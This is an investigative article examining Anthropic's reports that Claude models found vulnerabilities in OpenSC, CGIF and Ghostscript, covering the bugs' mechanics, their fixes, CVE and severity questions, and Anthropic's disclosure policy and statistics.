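As with Ghostscript, Claude first ran a fuzzer on OpenSC and then read the code, but neither worked. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude then searched for calls to functions that often cause vulnerabilities, and soon found several strcat calls in a row. They showed the code and wrote that Claude had identified a buffer overflow. Cyber Security News added that the buffer was 4,096 bytes long and could overflow only under specific conditions.

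In dangoodin's Mastodon thread, one person thought existing scanners should have found this bug in particular. Another was stunned that anyone would fix a strcat bug without immediately searching the rest of the code for more. OpenSC's developers had fixed a string-joining bug in 2018, so they had a reason to do that search.

Carlini and colleagues also found that existing fuzzers had seldom run the line, because so many preconditions have to hold first. OpenSC's fuzzers were finding many other bugs at the time. On 8 December 2025 alone, Jelen (2025), one of the project's maintainers, committed eleven fixes labelled with the names of fuzzing programs, three of them for access outside a buffer. Even a fuzzer that reached the strcat calls would have needed to supply about 4,000 bytes of text in the right places before anything went wrong.

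Conditions that stop a fuzzer don't necessarily stop an attacker. If a line runs only when three bytes of a card's reply have particular values, random replies will reach it about once in 16.8 million attempts, but someone who has read the code can program a card to reach it every time. If one of the conditions is an unusual setting on the victim's computer, though, an attacker can't set it through the card. Carlini and colleagues did not say which kind of condition they meant, so the low fuzzing count helps explain how a bug could have survived fuzzing but is little evidence of how dangerous it was.

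Carlini and colleagues described a proof of concept for both Ghostscript and CGIF, but for OpenSC they described only the code and Claude's reading of it. They may well have had a crash or sanitizer report for OpenSC and left it out, since they usually looked for one and wrote that they had validated every bug extensively before reporting it.

### The fix and the first release with it

Another participant in the Mastodon thread matched the printed code to OpenSC commit 9ab1daf2 and noticed that the project had published no security notice about it. Malcolm identified the same commit on 20 February. The commit replaced strcat with strlcat and came from pull request 3554, a proposed change that other developers could discuss before the maintainers accepted it.

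That pull request probably dates from late January 2026 or earlier. GitHub, which hosts OpenSC's code, numbers pull requests in the order people open them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-40510*, pull request 3558 fixed a different overflow in OpenSC, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) says that flaw was published on 26 January. The strcat commit was public by 6 February, the date of the links in lebovic's thread.

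The newest OpenSC release was then 0.26.1. On 24 February, Jelen (2026) announced a release candidate, or test version, of 0.27.0. The announcement covered new features and a new signing key for the Mac installers but did not mention strcat. Red Hat Bugzilla's *opensc-0.27.1 is available* (2026) contains automatic notices about new OpenSC versions for Fedora, a Linux distribution. The notice for the finished 0.27.0 arrived just after midnight on 31 March, and the one for 0.27.1 arrived that afternoon. Fedora moved 0.27.1 into its stable collections between 9 and 25 April.

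Version 0.27.0 is almost certainly the first full release with the fix. The commit was public more than two weeks before the release candidate, which also included the fix from the later pull request 3558. People who rely on official releases therefore waited almost eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, about two weeks longer than for Ghostscript. How much that mattered depends on whether an attacker could have used the bug.

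### Why the maintainers changed the code

The pull request contains the sentence "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Static analysis tools look for mistakes in code without running it. The author proposed replacing strcat with the "safe" strlcat (the quotation marks are the author's).

Eli Schwartz, of the Linux distribution Gentoo, replied to Malcolm the same day, quoting these lines. Schwartz thought the maintainers had acted "solely because they were fed up" with a stream of unwelcome security reports. In his view, they considered the change pointless and hoped AI tools would stop flagging the code once it no longer used strcat.

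The pull request's wording supports some of this. A developer who believed the buffer could overflow would normally mention it, and the quotation marks suggest the author was not very impressed with the replacement. OpenSC's developers do sometimes change code just to satisfy a tool. In April 2026, Jelen (2026) made a commit to "Make coverity happy about bounds". Coverity, a static analysis tool, had warned about an illegal memory access. Jelen explained that the call in question would have written zero bytes, and removed it because it was unnecessary anyway.

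But Jelen gave a reason there for thinking the warning was wrong. The lines Schwartz quoted contain no such argument about the strcat calls, and they don't support the word "solely". Real bugs get CVEs, as false alarms do. One example is OpenSC's string-joining bug from 2018, CVE-2018-16418, and openSUSE's *opensc added bounds checking.patch* introduced strlcat into the file that contained it. A developer who remembered this could reasonably call strcat a magnet for CVEs and want it gone, whether or not the latest report was correct. The maintainers also don't seem to treat outside reports in general as harassment. In six commits from 8 December, Jelen thanked Matteo Marini for reporting problems with uninitialised memory, where a program reads memory before storing anything in it.

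Neither Anthropic nor OpenSC's developers cleared this up on the mailing list. The thread's index lists only two messages, one from Malcolm and one from Schwartz. The only edit Carlini and colleagues noted on their post, dated 6 February, was to update the list of authors. Schwartz's explanation is therefore still an outsider's inference from a couple of sentences.

### Whether anyone could exploit it

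Other critics had based their doubts on the code rather than the maintainers' motives. On 9 February a commenter on Schneier's blog wrote that the OpenSC analysis "seems invalid", or at least that the printed code fragment left it entirely unclear whether or how anyone could exploit the bug. Mastodon user reverseics, replying to dangoodin, reported analysing one of the examples and finding nothing exploitable.

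The reply was probably about OpenSC, although it refers to the "first" vulnerability that Anthropic wrote about, and Ghostscript comes first in Anthropic's post. Reverseics conceded that the original code used "unsafe" functions, which fits strcat better than the Ghostscript flaw, a missing check before a call to one of the program's own functions. Reverseics also wrote "as far as I can tell", and left a second example alone because it would have taken too long to check.

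"Unsafe" can mean that strcat is risky in general, that this particular buffer can overflow, or that an attacker can make it overflow, so critics and defenders could both be partly right.

Nobody in the dispute denied that strcat is risky in general, but a particular call is harmless if the program has already limited the strings to lengths that fit in the buffer.

Whether OpenSC's buffer can overflow depends on how many strings the program joins and how long each can be. If the program reads each string's length from a single byte, no string can be longer than 255 bytes. Sixteen strings of that length total 4,080 bytes, which fit in a 4,096-byte buffer with the closing zero, so half a dozen strcat calls would be safe. If the program accepts strings of any length, two calls could overflow the buffer. The code that sets the limits may be in another file, so people who looked only at the printed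 fragment could easily disagree. Carlini and colleagues, who had the whole project to work from, concluded that the buffer could overflow. A sanitizer report would settle the point, but they did not publish one. The trade press has not added independent evidence; SC Media, for instance, listed the bug as a buffer overflow when describing what Anthropic had reported.

An attacker would also need control over the text. For OpenSC, that usually means building or programming a card that sends overlong replies. If the long strings come from the victim's own settings instead, even a real bug may be useless to anyone who can't already change them. Carlini and colleagues did not say where the strings came from. Reverseics, the only critic who reported a separate analysis, saw no way to exploit the bug. On the published evidence, the code was risky and deserved the fix, and an overflow is plausible,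 but the claim that the bug was a vulnerability is unproven.

The lack of a CVE number counts slightly against Anthropic here, because OpenSC's developers publish advisories even for minor flaws that an attacker with a card could trigger. One such flaw, an overflow listed in OSV's *CVE-2025-49010* (2026), has a severity score of only 3.8 and requires the attacker to have physical access while somebody is using a card. When Buildroot, a tool for building small Linux systems, adopted OpenSC 0.27.1, Perale's *package/opensc* (2026) listed five CVEs that the new version fixed, and the strcat bug was not among them. This suggests that the maintainers did not consider it a security problem.

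It doesn't prove that they were right, or even that they had thought about it. An overflow in OpenSC can be real and still go without a CVE for months. The one from pull request 3558 was not on Buildroot's list either, but it later became CVE-2026-40510. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026), VulnCheck, an outside security company, reserved that number on 13 April and published the entry on 29 May, four months after the flaw became public.

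### How other OpenSC flaws score

MITRE credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with finding another OpenSC flaw, CVE-2026-40510, a stack overflow in the code for the US government's PIV cards. To trigger it, an attacker must be physically present with a specially made card or USB device. The date and pull request number suggest that it came out of the same search as the strcat finding, but MITRE names no model, and Anthropic has not publicly linked the two.

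The flaw has three different severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) lists it at 1.0 under CVSS 4.0. Under CVSS 3.1, MITRE gives it 3.8 and AWS's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) gives it 6.8. The scores differ partly because CVSS 4.0 no longer uses the formulas given earlier, and partly because they rest on different assumptions. The 3.8 is based on a difficult attack that causes only a small loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while AWS's 6.8 fits an easy attack that ends in full control.

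Under version 3.1, 6.8 is also the highest score a flaw of this kind can get, as in the earlier example of a device the attacker plugs in. Physical access has a value of only 0.20 in the formula for ease of attack, so even a flaw that gives the attacker full control scores just below "high".

So if the strcat bug needed a specially made card, it could not have been high-severity by the usual calculation, even in the worst case. A scorer could get past 7.0 by arguing that the damage would spread beyond OpenSC's area of authority, or that the attacker could deliver the data without being physically present. Carlini and colleagues made neither argument publicly, and they may have used a different standard.

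The string-joining bug from 2018 came close to that limit, with a score of 6.6 under CVSS 3.0 according to the security company Mondoo. An attacker with a specially made card could use it to crash the program and possibly do more. Its score is the best available guide to how the newer strcat bug might have been rated if someone had shown that a card could trigger it, because the two bugs involved such similar coding mistakes and fixes.

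| OpenSC flaw | What the attacker has to supply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-16418, string joining | A specially made card | 6.6 (CVSS 3.0) |
| CVE-2025-49010 | A specially made card or USB device | 3.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
| CVE-2026-40510 | A specially made PIV card or USB device | 1.0 (CVSS 4.0); 3.8 or 6.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
| CVE-2026-40528 | A specially written profile file | 1.0 (CVSS 4.0) |
| The strcat finding of February 2026 | Not published | None |

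CVE-2026-40528 is the profile bug mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) credits it to Claude Mythos Preview. Claude, Trail of Bits and OpenSC's maintainer all rated it low. OSV's *CVE-2026-40528* (2026) gives it the same CVSS values as the PIV flaw, including physical access, even though the attacker needs a malicious file, not a card. Both release candidates of 0.27.0 still had the bug, but the maintainers fixed it before the final version.

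Mythos Preview found at least two more stack overflows in OpenSC, and Trail of Bits reported both to the maintainers on 25 March. Anthropic dates the patches to 29 March. In the first, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc* (2026), the program copies a card's reply into a fixed-size buffer without checking the reply's length. The second, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DD4RKCBA · opensc* (2026), comes from a loop that runs past the end of an array. Claude and Trail of Bits rated both medium, and Anthropic gives no rating from the maintainers. As with the profile bug, the model found them by reading the code, and according to Anthropic's entries, nobody had yet reproduced them by running the program.

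The unchecked card reply gives an attacker an obvious route, since the overflowing data comes straight from the card, yet Anthropic's model and outside reviewers still rated it medium. By that standard, the strcat bug seems unlikely to have been rated high, because it has many preconditions and no published route for an attacker.

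## CGIF: compressed data larger than its buffer

### How LZW compresses an image

CGIF has to reserve memory for a compressed image before it knows how long the compressed data will be, so it calculates the maximum possible length. That calculation left something out, which is easiest to see by working through a short example of LZW, the compression method.

A GIF image has a palette of up to 256 colours, and each pixel is a number that picks one of them. GIF compresses these numbers with LZW, a method that Terry Welch introduced in 1984, according to the guide *LZW*. The encoder turns its input into codes from 0 to 4095 and keeps a dictionary of what each code stands for. At the start, codes 0 to 255 stand for single colours, 256 means "clear" and 257 means "end". The encoder assigns codes from 258 upwards to longer sequences of colours as it meets them.

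For example, a row of seven pixels might alternate between red (colour 0) and white (colour 1), RWRWRWR. At each step, the encoder finds the longest sequence in its dictionary that matches the pixels ahead and writes the code for that sequence. It then adds the sequence plus the next pixel to the dictionary as a new entry.

| Pixels matched | Code written | New dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 256 (clear) | None |
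| R | 0 | 258 = RW |
| W | 1 | 259 = WR |
| RW | 258 | 260 = RWR |
| RWR | 260 | None, because the row has ended |
| None left | 257 (end) | None |

The encoder has written six codes for seven pixels. Codes are 9 bits long at first, so the row takes 54 bits instead of the 56 it would take at 8 bits per pixel. The saving is small here but grows with the size of the picture, because later dictionary entries are longer and one code can replace dozens of pixels. The file doesn't need to contain the dictionary, since the decoder can rebuild it from the codes as it reads them.

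After code 4095 the dictionary is full. The encoder can then write another clear code, which tells the decoder to discard every entry except the single colours, and both start rebuilding the dictionary. This helps when the picture changes, since sequences from a blue sky are of little use for the grass below it. But the *Cover Sheet for the GIF89a Specification* doesn't require a reset, and the encoder may keep using the full dictionary unchanged.

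### The missing term

Every code for image data stands for at least one pixel, so an image never needs more of these codes than it has pixels. Very short inputs reach that limit. The first three pixels of the example, RWR, need three data codes, plus a clear code and an end code. The compressed version therefore uses five codes for three pixels and is larger than the original.

CGIF's formula allowed for this. In its record of the flaw, Anthropic gives the calculation and the term that was missing from it:

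- room reserved = 1 initial clear code + 1 code per pixel + 1 end code
- longest possible output = 1 initial clear code + 1 code per pixel + every later clear code + 1 end code

Small images fit in the buffer because they cannot fill the compression dictionary and cause a reset. A 256-colour image starts with 3,838 free codes, and the encoder adds at most one dictionary entry for each code it writes. A 32 × 32 icon has only 1,024 pixels, so it cannot use them all. With larger images, CGIF did reset the dictionary, and it could then write more codes than it had reserved space for. The extra codes went past the end of a heap block, causing a heap overflow.

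In February, Carlini and colleagues described the mistake more loosely, writing that CGIF assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. But the formula allowed for two more codes than there were pixels, so whoever wrote it had considered the worst case and got it nearly right. The formula would have been correct if CGIF had kept its full dictionary, as the format permits, instead of resetting it.

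### Why full test coverage could miss it

Programmers often use coverage to measure how thorough their tests are. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of its decisions that have gone each possible way during the tests, such as "the dictionary is full" and "the dictionary is not full". Carlini and colleagues wrote that tests could have missed this bug even with 100% line and branch coverage.

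For example, suppose a program prints a shop's stock list, with 50 lines to a page. It reserves space for a heading, one line per item and a total. It also prints "continued" at each page break, but the programmer forgot to count those lines. For 120 items, it reserves 122 lines and may need 124.

Now suppose the program also merges identical items, and someone tests it with 120 items, 40 of them repeats. It prints 80 items, a heading, a total and one "continued", for a total of 83 lines. The test runs every line of code and takes both branches of the check for a full page. But the output still fits easily, so no error appears, even with an address sanitizer on.

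When CGIF compresses an ordinary picture, most codes stand for several pixels, so the data takes up far less than the reserved space and a few extra clear codes do no harm. The line that writes a clear code can run thousands of times without a fault, because the buffer overflows only when the total data written since the image began exceeds the reserved space.

Coverage-guided fuzzers are poorly suited to finding this bug, because resets after the first reach little or no new code. They also tend to select short inputs, which run faster, while this bug needs a long sequence of operations. CGIF's project page carries a fuzzing-status badge and describes tests that check whether the encoder still produces correct GIFs. Neither the fuzzing nor the tests had exposed the bug by December 2025.

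Carlini and colleagues concluded that finding the fault takes a conceptual understanding of LZW and of how GIF uses it. They added that LZW resembles byte-pair encoding, the method many language models use to split text into pieces. Their argument convincingly explains why fuzzers would miss the fault, but is weaker as an explanation of why people would. A programmer who knew LZW could find the missing term by checking the formula by hand, though apparently nobody had done so.

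### Which uses were exposed

The bug put programs at risk if they used CGIF to save pictures or videos from other people as GIFs. A program that saved its own charts as GIFs was at little risk, as long as outsiders couldn't influence the charts. The bug didn't make it dangerous to view a GIF or convert one to another format, because CGIF only writes GIFs.

The best documented route is libvips, a library that other software uses to resize and convert pictures. libvips' *What's new in 8.12* (2021) announced a new GIF writer built on CGIF. The old one used ImageMagick, another image program, and needed 5.6 seconds and about 220 MB of memory to make a thumbnail of a 140-frame clip. VIPS's *cgifsave.c*, a source file from version 8.18.0, still uses CGIF, but it includes the GIF writer only if CGIF was available when someone built the library, so some copies of libvips were never exposed.

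Websites that make animated thumbnails from visitors' uploads therefore have the most reason to worry. Their operators may not know that they run CGIF. The *cgif* page of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux machines, lists about 27,600 installations in the year to 30 November 2026. People asked for CGIF by name in only 420 of them, and the rest happened because another program needed it.

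Even on such a website, an attacker may not have had full control over the pixels that reached the encoder. Resizing an upload to a thumbnail replaces its pixels with newly calculated ones, and reducing a photograph to 256 colours changes them again. These steps make the encoder's input harder to control, but they don't rule out an attack.

### How severe it was

Anthropic's record lists only Claude's rating, "high", and the spaces for an outside security firm and the maintainer are blank. Anthropic (2026) says Claude gave this rating in its first analysis, before any outside review. Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed or lowered it.

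Anthropic doesn't publish the reasoning behind the rating either. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, criticised Anthropic for listing severities without the CVSS values that would explain them, and pointed out that the different assessors may not have used the same method.

If the overflow only causes a crash, the CVSS 3.1 scores are the same as for Ghostscript: 7.5 if it stops a website that converts uploads automatically, and 5.5 if someone has to open the picture on their own computer. The 7.5 drops to 5.9 if the attack on the website also depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as how the site resizes pictures, because the attack then counts as complex. Nobody has published evidence that the flaw could do more than cause a crash.

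"High" is therefore a fair rating for an automatic conversion service but somewhat too severe for most other uses. It is still better supported here than for the OpenSC bug, because Anthropic has published both the faulty calculation and a plausible way for outside data to reach it.

### The fix

Anthropic dates the discovery to 18 December 2025. It reported the flaw to CGIF's maintainer 32 days later, on 19 January 2026, and dates the patch to the same day. A same-day fix is plausible because the cause was one missing term. The record links to pull request 84 in CGIF's public repository, and Malcolm identified the commit as 07052feb, part of version 0.5.1.

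Version 0.5.1 was out by the next day. Collet (2026), in *remirepo/fedora spec file for libcgif*, logged the update for Fedora on 20 January. Debian's *News for package cgif* shows the version entering unstable, the development branch, on 21 January and testing on 27 January. Unlike Ghostscript and OpenSC users, CGIF users who kept up with releases had the fix about two weeks before Anthropic announced anything.

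At about the start of April, Debian's *Information on source package cgif* still listed CGIF 0.3.0 and 0.5.0 for the two stable versions of Debian, bookworm and trixie. Both CGIF releases predate the fix. The page had no entry for the LZW flaw, which has no CVE number to put it on Debian's list. No source gives the version in which the bug first appeared, so 0.3.0 may never have had it.

Anthropic published its record on the evening of 20 July 2026, Pacific time. It later switched its dates to UTC, which puts the publication on 21 July.

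### Where the record and the February post disagree

The record and the February post clearly concern the same flaw. Both describe a buffer in CGIF's LZW encoder that is too small because of clear codes, and Malcolm's commit and Anthropic's pull request point to the same repository. But the accounts conflict on two points, and Anthropic's notes on how to read its records don't explain either one.

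Sources disagree about which model found the bug. In their February post, Carlini and colleagues credited Claude Opus 4.6, while the record credits Claude Mythos Preview. The dates favour Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote on its disclosure dashboard in May that it had begun searching open-source software with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in February 2026. When that search began, the discovery was well over a month old and the fix was already in a release.

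The credit line varies between records. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GPA6MCZ6 · libvips/libvips*, for example, names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the finder of a flaw in libvips. By November, Anthropic had also changed the dashboard's introduction to refer to "Claude models, including an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview". The credit for the CGIF flaw could still be wrong, but Anthropic has not published a correction.

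The other conflict is over whether anyone had triggered the bug. According to the record, Claude found the flaw by static analysis, and the finding was "not yet dynamically reproduced". No trigger input or sanitizer output accompanies it. The February post, however, discussed CGIF mainly because of the proof of concept. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were surprised by how Claude had validated the bug, not by how it had found it.

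The record's title adds to the conflict. It looks like a folder name from an automated search, containing the names of the program and a fuzzing entry point and a time just after 2 a.m. on 18 December. That fits the method Carlini described in March, and a finding from such a search should have come with an input that triggered the sanitizer.

The record's wording may be weak evidence about whether anyone reproduced the bug. Anthropic created the record on 29 March, more than three months after the discovery, and left several fields empty, including the one for a fingerprint of the proof of concept. By Anthropic's definition, an empty field can mean either that the information was unknown or that the company did not include it. The phrase about reproduction also appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JBKARRJ7 · libvips/libvips*, the record of a flaw that has a CVE number and a rating from an outside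 firm. Anthropic says that these firms reproduce each issue they review, so the phrase may remain on records of bugs that somebody has reproduced.

The case that the flaw was real hardly depends on this, because the formula is plainly missing a term and the maintainer changed the code. It matters more for the February post's claim about Opus 4.6, since the post used CGIF as its example of a model proving a difficult bug by itself. The public evidence that the model did so is the team's own description.

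### CVE-2026-4985, a different bug

The CVE catalogue lists another CGIF flaw from the same year. OSV's *CVE-2026-4985* (2026), published on 27 March, describes an integer overflow in versions up to 0.5.2. An integer overflow happens when a whole number is too large for the fixed space a program has for it, so the stored value is wrong, much as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. In CGIF this could happen with an image's width and height when a program added a frame.

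The bug is in a different function and source file from the LZW flaw. It was still present in 0.5.1, the version that fixed Anthropic's finding, and OSV's entry doesn't mention Anthropic or Claude. Its CVSS 4.0 score is 5.3 (medium), with a limited loss of availability as the only harm. LinuxSecurity's *Fedora 44 libcgif Critical Integer Overflow Fix CVE-2026-4985* (2026) labels the same bug critical, but the Fedora notice it reproduces mentions only "potential undefined behavior", meaning code whose result the C language doesn't define.

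The entry was published shortly before the bug was fixed. When Salvatore reported the bug to Debian, CGIF's maintainer had not yet merged the patch named in the entry. Collet added the patch to Fedora's package on 31 March and updated the package the next day to version 0.5.3, which includes the patch.

| CGIF version | Date it entered Debian unstable | LZW flaw | CVE-2026-4985 |
|---|---|---|---|
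| 0.5.0 | 12 February 2025 | Probably present | Present |
| 0.5.1 | 21 January 2026 | Fixed | Present |
| 0.5.2 | 24 February 2026 | Fixed | Present |
| 0.5.3 | 2 April 2026 | Fixed | Fixed |

Debian's *CVE-2026-4985* page marks the CGIF packages in bookworm and trixie as vulnerable to the integer overflow. Those packages also lack the LZW fix, but a search by CVE number will show only the integer overflow, which is rated medium severity. Ubuntu's *Source Package* page lists CGIF 0.5.1 for Ubuntu 26.04, a long-term support release. That version of CGIF has the LZW fix but is in the range affected by CVE-2026-4985.

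## What happened to the other findings

On 20 February, Malcolm pointed out the missing CVE numbers and the two unreleased fixes in a message to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Malcolm also wondered whether the "other 498+ vulnerabilities", which nobody could look up, lacked CVEs too.

### From a commit to the user

Most Linux users get a project's software from a distribution such as Debian or Fedora, whose packagers build and test it first. Many distributions stay on an older version for years and rely on the CVE catalogue to find the security fixes they need to copy into it.

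For example, Ghostscript's developers fixed four older flaws in version 10.06.0 on 9 September 2025 and listed the CVE numbers in the release notes. Fedora was still using 10.05.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59800 ghostscript* (2026) shows that somebody opened a Fedora ticket for one of the flaws on 21 January 2026, using a tool that collects CVE entries. According to an update notice on the Linux news site LWN, the packager added fixes for three of the four flaws to the old version the same day. The ticket was opened 134 days after the Ghostscript release and closed six days later, on 27 January.

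Without a CVE, there is no such ticket, and a packager has to notice the commit some other way. That may be why Debian's stable versions still had the unfixed CGIF in April. Companies that scan their machines for known CVEs will also miss the flaw. Even an advisory can be of little help without a CVE. Snyk's *GHSA-6q6w-ff4v-hgr5 Affecting ghostscript package, versions &lt;10.07.0-r0* (2026) tells users of one supplier's Ghostscript package to upgrade, but it has no CVE and doesn't describe the flaw. Snyk, a security company, rates it "low" by default until a real score is available. Nothing links that advisory to Claude's finding.

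### Whether CVEs came later

No public CVE entry matches any of the three February flaws. On 2 November, Anthropic's list of public CVEs for its findings had no entries for Ghostscript or CGIF, and its one OpenSC entry was for the later bug in reading profile files. One of the two CVE numbers that Ghostscript's developers applied for in March could still be for Claude's finding.

CVE-2026-40510 is the OpenSC entry most likely to be confused with the flaw fixed in February, because it credits Nicholas Carlini. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44840 · Opensc · Opensc* (2026) lists its fix as commit 3f24f0b, whereas Malcolm traced the February fix to 9ab1daf2.

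Anthropic's totals give a rough answer to Malcolm's wider question. By November, Anthropic knew that 629 of the flaws its models had found and it had reported were patched. Maintainers and other authorities had issued 230 CVE numbers for its findings, including some that were still unpatched. Unless many of those numbers cover several findings, more than six in ten of the patched flaws have no CVE. There were also 503 GitHub Security Advisories, notices that projects can publish on the code-hosting site with or without a CVE. It is therefore normal for a flaw found this way to have no CVE, and a missing one is little evidence of what the maintainer thought of the flaw, except perhaps in a project like OpenSC that usually publishes CVEs.

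### How Anthropic discloses a flaw

In February, Anthropic's own researchers validated the first findings. Anthropic now pays six outside security firms to check what its models find. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer, who decides whether to publish an advisory. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because a maintainer has asked for them.

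Anthropic aims to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the maintainer, whether or not a fix exists. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally accept the maintainer's view.

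The policy has a separate rule for fixed flaws, which Garrity thought contradicted the first one. The policy promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but it also said Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Both can hold if the earlier date is for a brief notice and the later one is for the full details, but a maintainer could easily misread them.

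Trail of Bits reported the six later Ghostscript overflows on 5 April, so the 90-day period ended on 4 July. The 45-day period that began with the patch ended on 5 July. Anthropic published the details on 17 August, 134 days after the report. That was one day inside the 135-day limit (90 plus 45) that Carlini and colleagues had set in their April post for the flaws they were withholding there.

Anthropic had published its disclosure principles by 6 March, when Ben Asher and colleagues mentioned them. The February post would not have met the 45-day rule. Carlini and colleagues described the CGIF flaw 17 days after it was fixed, and the Ghostscript and OpenSC flaws before any release contained the fixes. The rule may not have existed yet, and the fixes were already public, but people using the released versions of those two programs would have been better off if Carlini and colleagues had waited.

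Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, cuts the 90-day deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. It also cuts the wait after a patch from 45 days to 30. The changes apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a bug, another probably can too, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months.

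VulnCheck found 18 published findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found those bugs themselves or heard about them from someone else.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it has not published some high- and critical-severity flaws whose deadlines have passed. It is giving their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. More project names may therefore appear around the turn of the year, possibly including some from the February search.

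### Checking details that are still secret

Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each hash is a 512-bit number computed from a document. Anyone who has the document can compute the hash, but nobody can recover the document from the hash, and changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, readers can compute its hash and compare it with the one published earlier. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the text since it published the hash.

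The sealed document includes the project's name, a description of the bug, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, as far as these were known at the time. So Anthropic couldn't quietly lower Claude's original rating after a maintainer disagreed with it. The hash shows that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the text is right.

The matching hash also adds nothing to the evidence that Claude found the CGIF flaw in December. The commitment dates on the list come from Anthropic's own records, and the company leaves unknown fields blank. It gives a commitment date of 8 May 2026 for the CGIF flaw, by which time the fix had been public for 109 days and the February post for three months.

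### The counts

Anthropic opened its public dashboard in May with figures for 22 May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported most of those first counts, and Garrity gave the split between reviewed and direct reports. The latest figures are for 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used them on 30 November.

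| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
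| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVEs and GitHub advisories | 88 | 733 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. "Confirmed" means only that the bug is real, so the figure includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. For example, if a firm confirms nine of ten findings, but two of the nine were already known and the maintainer sees no reason to fix another, the confirmation rate is 90% but the project has learned of only six new bugs worth fixing.

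The rate also can't be applied to the candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed. Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the firms probably did not get a random sample, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says it gives priority to findings that look high or critical, so the remaining candidates may well be less reliable. Their number grew from about 21,000 in May to 31,590 in November, even though the firms had by then reviewed more than three times as many findings as they had by May.

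Nearly two-thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Its figure of 5,087 disclosed "vulnerabilities" is therefore a count of reports, most of which no outside firm has checked. The count fell between October and November because Anthropic removed some reports it had withdrawn and many duplicates, which some earlier totals had included.

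Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed bugs, though a slower one. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Many of the reports are recent and volunteers have to deal with them, so the low share is not evidence that the other reports are wrong. Some of the delay occurs before maintainers receive a report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by that route, and it says the firms and its own staff don't have time to report the rest.

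### How well the severity ratings hold up

The original claim was about high-severity flaws, so the severity ratings matter as much as the number of real bugs. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with the outside firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. Of the 1,128 findings Claude rated high, the firms rated 1,093 (97%) high or critical. Claude's critical ratings were less reliable. The firms agreed with 170 of the 302 and rated another 110 high.

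The 97% looks much better than the 62.4% that eWeek reported for an earlier batch, but selection may explain most of the difference. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure list, and their number is almost the same as the number reported after review. The list would exclude findings that a firm rejected, and those that a firm had downgraded to low would have had less priority for reporting. The 97% is therefore a good sign for reports that reach a maintainer by this route, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's raw "high" ratings are right.

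Help Net Security compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers for the 27 findings that had CVEs in the May figures. Claude had rated 23 of them high or critical, but only 17 had those ratings after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. Of the eight that Claude had rated critical, one stayed critical. Another received a low score of 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The people who run the project knew this, but Claude could not easily see it in the source code.

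Those ratings came from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, and the sample was only 27 findings. They still suggest that some of the original "high-severity" findings would lose that label if their maintainers rated them, though the human validators in February may already have caught some of the overrated ones.

### Whether the original 500 are in the totals

The totals include at least one of the original findings, because the CGIF flaw has a record. They cover findings by all Claude models since 1 November 2025, a period that includes the February search. Anthropic has probably added many of the other original findings too. But it has never published a list of the 500 or marked them in its records, so nobody outside the company can tell how many the maintainers have received, accepted or patched.

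Neither the credit for a discovery nor the date it entered Anthropic's tracker reliably identifies the other findings from the original 500. The CGIF record credits Mythos Preview, although Carlini and colleagues had credited Opus 4.6. The CGIF flaw entered the tracker on 29 March, less than a minute after the six Ghostscript overflows that Trail of Bits later reported, and Anthropic was probably importing older findings in bulk that day. The tracker date therefore can't rule those six out of the original 500. The only evidence against including them is their credit to Mythos Preview, and that credit may be wrong for CGIF.

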